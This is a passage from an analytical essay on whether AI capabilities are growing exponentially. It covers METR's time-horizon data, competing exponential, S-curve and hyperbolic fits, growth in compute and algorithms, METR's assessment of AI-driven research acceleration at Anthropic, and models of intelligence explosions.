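The two multiples in O'Neill and colleagues' forecast imply that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. But they also cite a framework for assessing general intelligence on which GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, about twice as much. They caution that the exponential trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Even if it does, the multiple refers only to task length.

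### Exponential computing power and linear progress

The economist Robin Hanson argues in the blog post *Lognormal Jobs* that exponentially improving computers may change society only at a steady pace. He supposes that a computer needs a certain amount of computing power to replace people in each kind of job, with some jobs requiring millions of times more than others. He also supposes that these requirements follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. When computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm rises at a constant rate, so computers take over jobs at a fairly constant rate.

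Suppose that computing power doubles every year and that one standard deviation of the bell curve is ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. If computers can already do 16% of jobs, the next 20 years look like this:

| Year | Computing power | Share of jobs computers can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 32 | 31% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 50% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 69% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 84% |

Computing power grows a million-fold, and the share of jobs rises by 15 to 19 percentage points every five years.

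How reassuring this is depends on how widely the requirements vary. If one standard deviation were a single doubling, computers would go from doing 16% of jobs to doing 84% in two years. Hanson expects clusters of jobs to produce bursts and lulls, and a comment under his post suggests that jobs may cluster at the difficult end, in which case the largest changes would come late. He thinks displacement has been relatively steady so far, but that can't show whether a cluster lies ahead.

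A commentary against AI regulation in City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, quotes Hanson and suggests that only the hardest problems may remain and that progress is already slowing. This goes further than Hanson's argument, which implies a slowdown after the peak of a bell curve but doesn't show where the peak is. The commentary offers little evidence that AI has passed the peak, and the ECI has risen faster since late 2024 than before.

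Hanson's argument is also compatible with METR's exponential chart. Suppose a test suite has ten tasks for every doubling of task length. If models' horizon doubles every four months, they will master about ten more tasks in that time. The number of tasks they master then grows linearly, while the length of the longest ones grows exponentially.

The relation between computing power and capability depends on the scale in the same way. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms. Capabilities may consequently grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between, according to the report. Ho and colleagues studied three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing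 power. On average, ten times as much computing power added 0.39 units of capability, or about nine ECI points. By their conversion, that multiplies the time horizon by about four, so adding a fixed number of points to the index multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The estimate is rough because each family had only four models and the effect differed considerably between families.

### Human time and dates

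Even so, the choice of scale is not arbitrary. An hour of human work has a practical meaning that a point on the ECI lacks. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and a ten-hour job takes ten times as long as a one-hour job. Nguyen and Fithian regard this link to something outside the test as the key idea behind METR's chart. The ECI can combine far more kinds of benchmarks because it has no such link, but its scores are harder to interpret. The statement that time horizons are growing exponentially is a clear claim about a quantity people understand.

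When the length of the tasks an AI model can complete grows exponentially, the consequences don't necessarily grow in proportion. A model that can do a 40-hour hacking job may be far more than 40 times as dangerous as one that can do a one-hour job, if breaking into a power grid takes the longer job. It could also be hardly more dangerous, if defenders can stop both. An advocate of regulation would therefore need evidence about harm as well as task length.

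The date when a model first manages a given task doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. For the 40-hour task in the earlier example, the conversion that Ho and colleagues use gives a capability of 3.35. GPT-5 is at 2.65, so at 0.55 units a year the frontier reaches 3.35 about 15 months after GPT-5. On the horizon scale, the frontier starts at about three hours with GPT-5 and needs 3.7 doublings of 4.1 months each, which also takes about 15 months, so a legislature would have the same amount of time whichever scale it was shown.

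A forecaster who expects steady progress has to specify whether a capability will grow by a constant amount or by a constant factor. METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in 29 months. Reaching 40 hours would take another 25 years if the horizon kept gaining the same number of minutes each month, but 17 months if it kept multiplying at the same rate. The evidence so far strongly favours multiplication.

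*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones rather than combining them into one number, and comparing models' outputs side by side to see how much they have improved. For a regulator, a milestone might be the first model that can break into a well-defended network without help. It is much easier to tell whether a model has done this than whether it is twice as capable as the last one. However, a milestone alone gives no warning before a model reaches it. Predicting the date still requires a measure that rises beforehand and a reason to think it will keep rising along the same curve.

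## Whether the data can tell an exponential from an S-curve

No real quantity can grow exponentially forever. People who doubt that AI will keep improving at its present rate often say that its growth will follow an S-curve, as an epidemic's does. An S-curve steepens until its *inflection point* and then flattens towards a ceiling. METR's time horizons could lie on the early part of such a curve. Distinguishing it from an exponential depends on how far the two curves have separated and how precise the measurements are.

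### Why the two curves look alike

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. If the time horizon followed one, it would be

S(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/d))

Here K is the ceiling, m is the date of the inflection point and d is the doubling time at the start. Long before m, the power of 2 in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential E(t) = K × 2^((t − m)/d). Dividing one by the other gives

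S(t) / E(t) = 1 − S(t)/K

The percentage by which the S-curve is below the exponential is equal to the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, for example, it is 5% lower than the exponential. The table shows the two curves for a ceiling of 64 hours and an initial doubling time of four months.

| Months from inflection point | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
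| −16 | 4 hours | 3.8 hours | 6% |
| −12 | 8 hours | 7.1 hours | 11% |
| −8 | 16 hours | 12.8 hours | 20% |
| −4 | 32 hours | 21.3 hours | 33% |
| 0 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 50% |
| +4 | 128 hours | 42.7 hours | 67% |
| +8 | 256 hours | 51.2 hours | 80% |

Time horizon measurements are too imprecise to show the early differences between an exponential and an S-curve. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), the error bars have usually extended a factor of about two in each direction, and they are wider for the newest models. Growth could have already reached the S-curve's inflection point, where the horizon is half what the exponential predicts, and a single measurement might not reveal it.

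Researchers have more than one measurement, and comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual values. But they have to estimate the original exponential from the same points, and a slightly longer doubling time hides part of the shortfall. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's chart shows a trend over years but not over months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously more capable, yet METR's intervals for the two overlap substantially.

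If growth is logistic, the doubling time should lengthen from the start. A doubling time that begins at d becomes d/(1 − f) when the curve reaches a fraction f of its ceiling, so it is a quarter longer at 20% of the ceiling and twice as long at the inflection point. METR's estimated doubling time has instead fallen, from 196 days for models since 2019 to 89 days for models since 2024. This is evidence against a single S-curve spanning the whole record and now close to its ceiling, but it doesn't rule out a series of S-curves, in which a new technology takes off as an old one levels off.

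### A fit with its inflection point in 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the paper.

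They also fitted a model with two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models without it. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was levelling off when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and reasoning then kept overall growth looking exponential. The projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

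Ge and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, slows as it passes each one, and levels off after the last. The theorem assumes that AI progress has this form and that no new technology is added, so it can't show that progress does have this form. Growth in the theorem's simplified model can only slow, so it can't reproduce the shortening doubling times in METR's data. The model they fitted can, because it adds reasoning partway through.

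The paper compares five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between each curve and METR's horizons. The square root of this error gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
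| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is not a fair test, because they measured every error on the same data they used to fit the curves, and their curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are, rather than to offer a rigorous one of their own. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract describes the same aim and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

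### Errors in minutes and errors in multiples

Much of the single S-curve's advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured its errors. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon in minutes. A 10% error is about half a minute for GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes, but 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes. Because the errors are squared, the second counts about 1,000 times as much as the first. If a curve missed all 15 models by the same percentage, the newest five would contribute more than 90% of the total squared error.

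METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the original horizons of those five models as 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. The last four span seven months, during which the horizon rose by 79 minutes in fairly even steps. On a linear axis, that rise looks like a straight line, as an S-curve does around its inflection point. It also corresponds to a doubling time of about eight months, close to METR's long-run estimate of seven. The same four points can therefore suggest either that growth has stopped accelerating or that it is still exponential at roughly its long-run rate.

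Fitting the logarithm of the horizon is better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. Fitting in minutes gives the most weight to the longest horizons, which are the least certain in minutes. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that typically misses by five minutes fits the points much more closely than their accuracy justifies. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data contained only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the horizons of 2025's frontier models fell.

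### The implied ceiling and the models that followed

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The fitted curve's inflection point, 6 June 2025, falls between the releases of o3, at 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, at 109 minutes. The curve must therefore be at about 100 to 110 minutes on that date, which implies a ceiling of 200 to 220 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

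METR had already measured a model above that ceiling. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper came out, it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. Ge and colleagues didn't include Opus 4.5, though it came out in the same month as the newest model in their sample. The confidence interval for its horizon started at 110 minutes, below the ceiling, so this measurement alone couldn't refute the curve.

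Eleven days after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts its horizon after the March correction at 11 hours and 59 minutes, more than three times the ceiling. The comparison is slightly unfair because METR had switched to its larger suite, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% puts it at 5.2 to 5.7 hours, around the lower bound of Opus 4.6's 95% interval. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, was too capable for the suite to measure reliably.

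The single S-curve levelled off far too low, and the long-run exponential was also too low. Cotra calculated that if the best time horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by February. The model with base and reasoning ability was supposed to match METR's long-run exponential until July, so it shared that error.

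Its predicted plateau after July is harder to check, because METR did not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. On the longer tasks METR introduced in November, some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This is evidence against a general plateau, though other capabilities may have levelled off. A plateau on the earlier suite would have been ambiguous, because it had no tasks longer than 30 hours and measured time horizons would eventually have flattened even if the models had kept improving.

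METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its chart, because it has seen no slowdown and because, with data from only the left side of an S-curve, small differences can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' fit illustrates the second problem. That sensitivity also makes it hard to prove that no ceiling is near.

### Curves that agree about the past

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data from early 2026 tested more shapes. A Bayesian analysis starts with prior probabilities for the unknown quantities and updates them on the data. This one estimated the difficulty of the tasks, the ability of the models and the trend in ability all at once, using models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. It tried four trends:

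- a straight line in ability, which gives an exponential horizon
- a quadratic curve, which gives growth faster than exponential
- a power law, which can bend either way and in this case bent upwards
- a saturating curve, which levels off.

All four curves fitted the data about equally well and were about as good as each other at predicting results left out of the fit. Each had a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual result (1 or 0), of about 0.067. Adding METR's older models didn't change the ranking much, although the trend then had a kink that no single smooth curve captured well.

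The four curves gave very different forecasts. The saturating curve almost never reached a horizon of one month. The other three eventually pass any threshold, including one of 125 years of human work, which the analysis took from a forecast of when AI will automate programming. With equal weight on the two faster-than-exponential curves, the average date for reaching that threshold at 80% success was April 2031. The exponential curve reached it about 1.7 years later. Because the data hardly favoured any of the four curves, an analyst's confidence in a plateau would depend mostly on how confident they were before seeing the data.

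Epoch AI used a stricter test in its April 2026 study of acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of curve to data from models released before a cut-off date, used each curve to predict the results of later models, mainly over the next six months, then repeated this with later cut-offs. For the logarithm of METR's time horizon, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, were among the best predictors. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't give a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves levelled off, so the study didn't test an S-curve directly. But Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier had sped up, which is hard to reconcile with an inflection point in June 2025. Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues agree that reasoning models changed the trend, but their results differ on whether growth has since begun to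 slow.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Other people have fitted METR's data with a curve that bends the opposite way. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, written after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, uses the formula

horizon = C / (T − t)^q

As the date t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and the horizon becomes infinite. AI could then do software tasks of any length, which the post distinguishes from a wider technological singularity. The exponent q controls how abruptly the horizon rises, and the fitted date T depends heavily on it.

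| q | Date of infinite horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The post favoured values of q up to 3 and reported that even with q = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. A commenter then found that the code had fitted the hyperbola in minutes and the exponential in logarithms, but had compared their errors in minutes. When he fitted both in minutes, the exponential had the smaller total error, 0.107 against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author accepted the correction and added that the idea had not yet been confirmed experimentally. The first three dates have since passed.

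The original results also contained a clue that the exponential was better. The hyperbola's error kept falling as q rose to 40, and the hyperbola approaches an ordinary exponential as q increases if the singularity at T also moves further away.

The hyperbola and Ge and colleagues' S-curve both gained an advantage over METR's exponential because the analysts had fitted the exponential to logarithms and then scored it in minutes. The comparison with the hyperbola seemed to favour infinite growth, and the comparison with the S-curve seemed to favour a plateau.

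There is still a theoretical reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth at some point. An AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a horizon measured relative to human performance is probably already growing hyperbolically, while METR's own measure, which uses a fixed success rate, is probably growing exponentially. But the data provide little evidence of when or how sharply the curve would bend. METR notes that in the AI Futures timelines model, changing how quickly the doublings speed up can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

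### Dating the end of an exponential

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies to people who say that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves). He agrees, but objects that this doesn't show when it will happen. His first example is UN demographers, who repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling. His second is energy forecasters, who made the same mistake year after year about the growth of solar power. His third is the paper by Ge and colleagues.

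Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often predictions of a flattening are right. He also gives a case in which growth did stop. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, each with its own S-curve, then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

Alexander argues that the best way to predict when growth will flatten is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist, for example, can use the number of people left to infect. For those who lack that understanding, he recommends *Lindy's Law*, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted a years has a chance of a/(a + s) of lasting at least another s years. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026.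 Its chance of lasting at least two more years is therefore 7/9, or 78%, and its chance of ending sooner is 22%, as he says in the essay. The median remaining duration is seven years.

The rule assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its duration, and Alexander admits he isn't sure what the probability distribution would mean for AI. The estimate also depends on which trend is used. The faster growth that began around 2024 was only about two years old when he wrote, so the same formula gives it a 50% chance of ending within another two. An advocate who relies on a four-month doubling time therefore can't cite the better odds that the formula gives the older seven-month trend.

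Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some frightening level should either present a model of what drives progress or explain why they reject the default. This is a reasonable reply to someone who is sure of a plateau. But the default already supports a critic who says only that the trend might end soon, since it gives that a 22% chance, which is not negligible.

### How much difference a ceiling would make

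Even a correct prediction of an S-curve may hardly change the date that matters to a legislature. By the formula at the start of this section, a curve that reaches a threshold at a fraction f of its ceiling gets there later than the exponential by −log₂(1 − f) doublings. For a threshold of 40 hours and an initial doubling time of four months, the delays are:

| Ceiling | Delay in reaching 40 hours |
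|---|---|
| 400 hours | under 3 weeks |
| 80 hours | 4 months |
| 50 hours | 9 months |
| 44 hours | 14 months |
| 40 hours or less | never reaches it |

The objection therefore matters only if the ceiling is below the dangerous level or not far above it. Saying only that growth must flatten eventually gives no reason to expect either.

The objection is stronger against long extrapolations. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 40 hours takes 1.7 doublings, or about seven months if each doubling takes four months. Going from 12 hours to 167, a month of full-time work, takes 3.8 doublings, or 15 months. A forecast for the 2030s may need ten or more, and the trend could slow during any of them. The horizons measured so far can't show when it will slow, so any estimate of the ceiling has to come from the causes of the growth.

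## Reasons to expect the trend to hold, slow or speed up

AI developers make each generation of models more capable mainly by using more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and by finding better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Each tenfold increase in effective compute seems to add roughly the same amount of ability, so time horizons should keep growing exponentially as long as developers can keep both inputs growing exponentially.

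### How fast the inputs are growing

Genewein and colleagues estimated in 2026 that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which is close to what older estimates of growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency imply together. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. That estimate was very uncertain, with an interval of five to 14 months.

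Much of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that it would pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $80 billion in 2032. Companies could pay that only if their revenue or their investors' confidence grew nearly as fast.

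Physical limits may slow the growth of training compute around 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that compute could keep growing at about its usual rate until then, reaching roughly 10,000 times what GPT-4 needed, and that electricity and chip manufacturing were the tightest constraints. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, estimated that at some point between 2026 and 2032 developers would be training on all the public text people have written. Developers can partly get round this by having models generate training data, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

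A shortage of one input would probably lengthen the doubling time rather than stop the growth. On Ho and colleagues' rough estimate of what extra training compute adds, growth of 4.5-fold a year accounts for about 0.25 of the 0.55 units that ability at the frontier gains each year. Better algorithms and training methods account for the rest. The same researchers' conversion from ability to time horizons then gives:

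| Growth in training compute | Yearly gain in ability | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | 0.55 units | 4.1 months |
| 2.1-fold a year | 0.42 units | 5.3 months |
| None | 0.30 units | 7.6 months |

The last row is too optimistic because researchers need compute to test new algorithms and would find fewer without it. But even if training compute stopped growing, this calculation would put the doubling time close to METR's original seven months.

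### The case for a slowdown from 2027

The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes some of the recent rapid growth to reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Developers could expand RL very quickly because they started with so little. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, and one unit on RL. Ten times as much RL raises the total from 101 units to 110, or by 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 200 units to 1,100. After that, RL can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute budget.

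Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, also expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. In his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model to compare the effects of training the model with more RL and letting it think for longer before it answered. On a mathematics exam, a gain that took ten times as much thinking took about 100 times as much RL. If that ratio holds generally, improving models with RL takes a lot of compute, and the gains of 2024 and 2025 came from an expansion of RL that developers can't repeat. Longer thinking also has a drawback, since the developer has to pay for it every time someone uses the model.

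One reply is that Ord's ratio comes from a single early model and that researchers may learn to get more from each unit of RL. Another is that something else may become the main source of growth, just as RL did when gains from pretraining became harder to get. METR's study of Anthropic, described below, lends some support to the second reply. METR found faster progress without faster growth in training compute, and no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. METR isn't confident in its assessment of these possible bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times as it learned more. The slowdown had not appeared by October 2026, but Ord's forecast is mostly about the years after that.

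Companies may also slow down on purpose. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's 30 November announcement that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if horizons double every four months, six weeks is only about a third of a doubling, and other companies can keep going in the meantime.

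### METR's study of Anthropic

The case for faster growth rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors that in turn do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have long said that their models help with research. Until November 2026, outsiders had little evidence beyond the companies' own statements of how much the models helped.

METR then examined Anthropic unusually closely for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. The data included test scores for unreleased models, compute budgets, records of algorithmic improvements and staff surveys. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October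 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That result depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz grants on his blog, thezvi, that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's own estimate, which it had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

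The estimated speed-up also depends on where the analyst starts the new trend. In April 2026, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its index, one for earlier models and one for later ones. When the second line began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. When it began with Opus 4.6, less than three months later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3, because the second line then depended largely on the jump to Mythos Preview.

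Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant to a legislature, because a dangerous ability could come from any leading company. Epoch AI's public index, which covers all of them, has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals during part of the period, and METR warns that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

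These figures differ enough to affect when a law would be needed. In the earlier example, a four-month doubling time put 40-hour tasks 21 months away. If the speedup applies in full to time horizons, that becomes 15 months with a speedup of 1.4 and 11 months with 1.9.

### Whether AI caused the speedup

METR is confident that the speedup didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think any of them could explain why it lasted.

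Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant. AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, though the researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the main reasons for the 80% figure. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and METR's own staff disagreed about it.

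Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and may have gained from looking like the fastest-moving company, but the finding contradicted its published risk assessment. Neither organisation had an obvious reason to invent a speedup. It is harder to know whether the hidden evidence would persuade someone who doubted that AI had caused the speedup.

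METR gives several reasons it may have overestimated the speedup. Causes other than AI may have contributed more than it thinks, and the index consists mainly of tasks that software can check, so progress on less well-defined work may be slower. METR could also have underestimated the speedup, since some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended and the index has sometimes risen less than models' practical usefulness.

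### What Anthropic said before and after

Anthropic had published or gathered several measures of how much AI was helping it, and they differ widely.

| Date (2026) | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| March | Staff members' own output with Mythos Preview (median of 130 answers) | 4 times |
| April to June | Lines of code per engineer | 8 times |
| August | Speed of Anthropic's research, in its public risk report | less than 2 times |
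| October | Staff members' own productivity with the best internal model | 12 times |
| October | METR's estimate of how fast capabilities are improving | about 2 times |

Most of the disagreement arises because these are different quantities. An engineer who writes eight times as much code doesn't finish eight times as many projects, because someone still has to choose the projects, run the experiments and check the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Anthropic also thought the fourfold estimate was a little high, according to The Decoder, and pointed to METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR treated the October answers, which came from informal polls on a messaging app, as very weak evidence.

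Some of Anthropic's other figures measure the models' own performance. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest and least well-specified programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In a test of how much models can speed up training software, the best result rose from about three times the original speed to about 52 times in just under a year. No outsider had audited these numbers, and Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares.

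Anthropic was more cautious in its August 2026 risk report. Benzinga (2026) summarises the report as saying that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident in that judgment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR later read a private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in that version was just below a twofold speedup, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

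Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

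### How much faster the researchers must be working

A doubling in the pace of progress implies a much bigger change in the work of the people who produce it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that change. Cotra took no part in her METR colleagues' study and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

Effective compute grows through both training compute and algorithms. METR found no speedup in training compute, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. If each had been contributing one unit, algorithms would now have to contribute three for the total to go from two to four. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old rate, which allows for some uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it AI caused.

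Researchers also need compute for experiments, so their labour is only one input to better algorithms. Cotra assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. With no change in experiment compute, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She roughly estimates that AI is now multiplying researchers' labour by about ten.

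She notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold gain that employees reported. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because METR puts little weight on those polls. The answer also depends heavily on the assumed speedup. If the true speedup is 1.3 instead of 2, algorithmic progress needs to be only 1.6 times as fast, and labour only about 2.6 times as large, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

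In April, when Anthropic reported the fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Both may have been right about the models of the time, but if Cotra is right about October, the situation changed within about six months.

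### When feedback leads to an explosion

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Better models would speed up research, which would produce still better models sooner. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find as AI labour grows.

The usual way to model it is with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

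where A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is how fast it increases, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential even though AI is helping. If r is above 1, capability follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity on a finite date.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains where r comes from in recent models. They borrow an economic theory in which progress depends on the amount of research labour raised to a power λ. This power is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. A second number, β, represents how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, and making them more efficient increases the amount of research labour in proportion, then

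r = 1 + λ − β

With λ = 0.7, growth is explosive if β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) but slower than exponential if β = 0.9 (r = 0.8). Nobody has measured λ or β precisely for AI research, and METR's finding that diminishing returns were not yet strong suggests only that β isn't very large. Ord also points out that A in these models is usually the efficiency of AI systems rather than their intelligence.

His main objection is that the equation leaves out the *generation time*, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are then 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and they total less than 12 months however many generations there are. Capability could therefore grow without limit within a year. But if every generation takes at least a month, there can be at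 most 12 in a year, and capability stays finite however much each generation adds. Training runs, experiments and safety tests can each set such a minimum.

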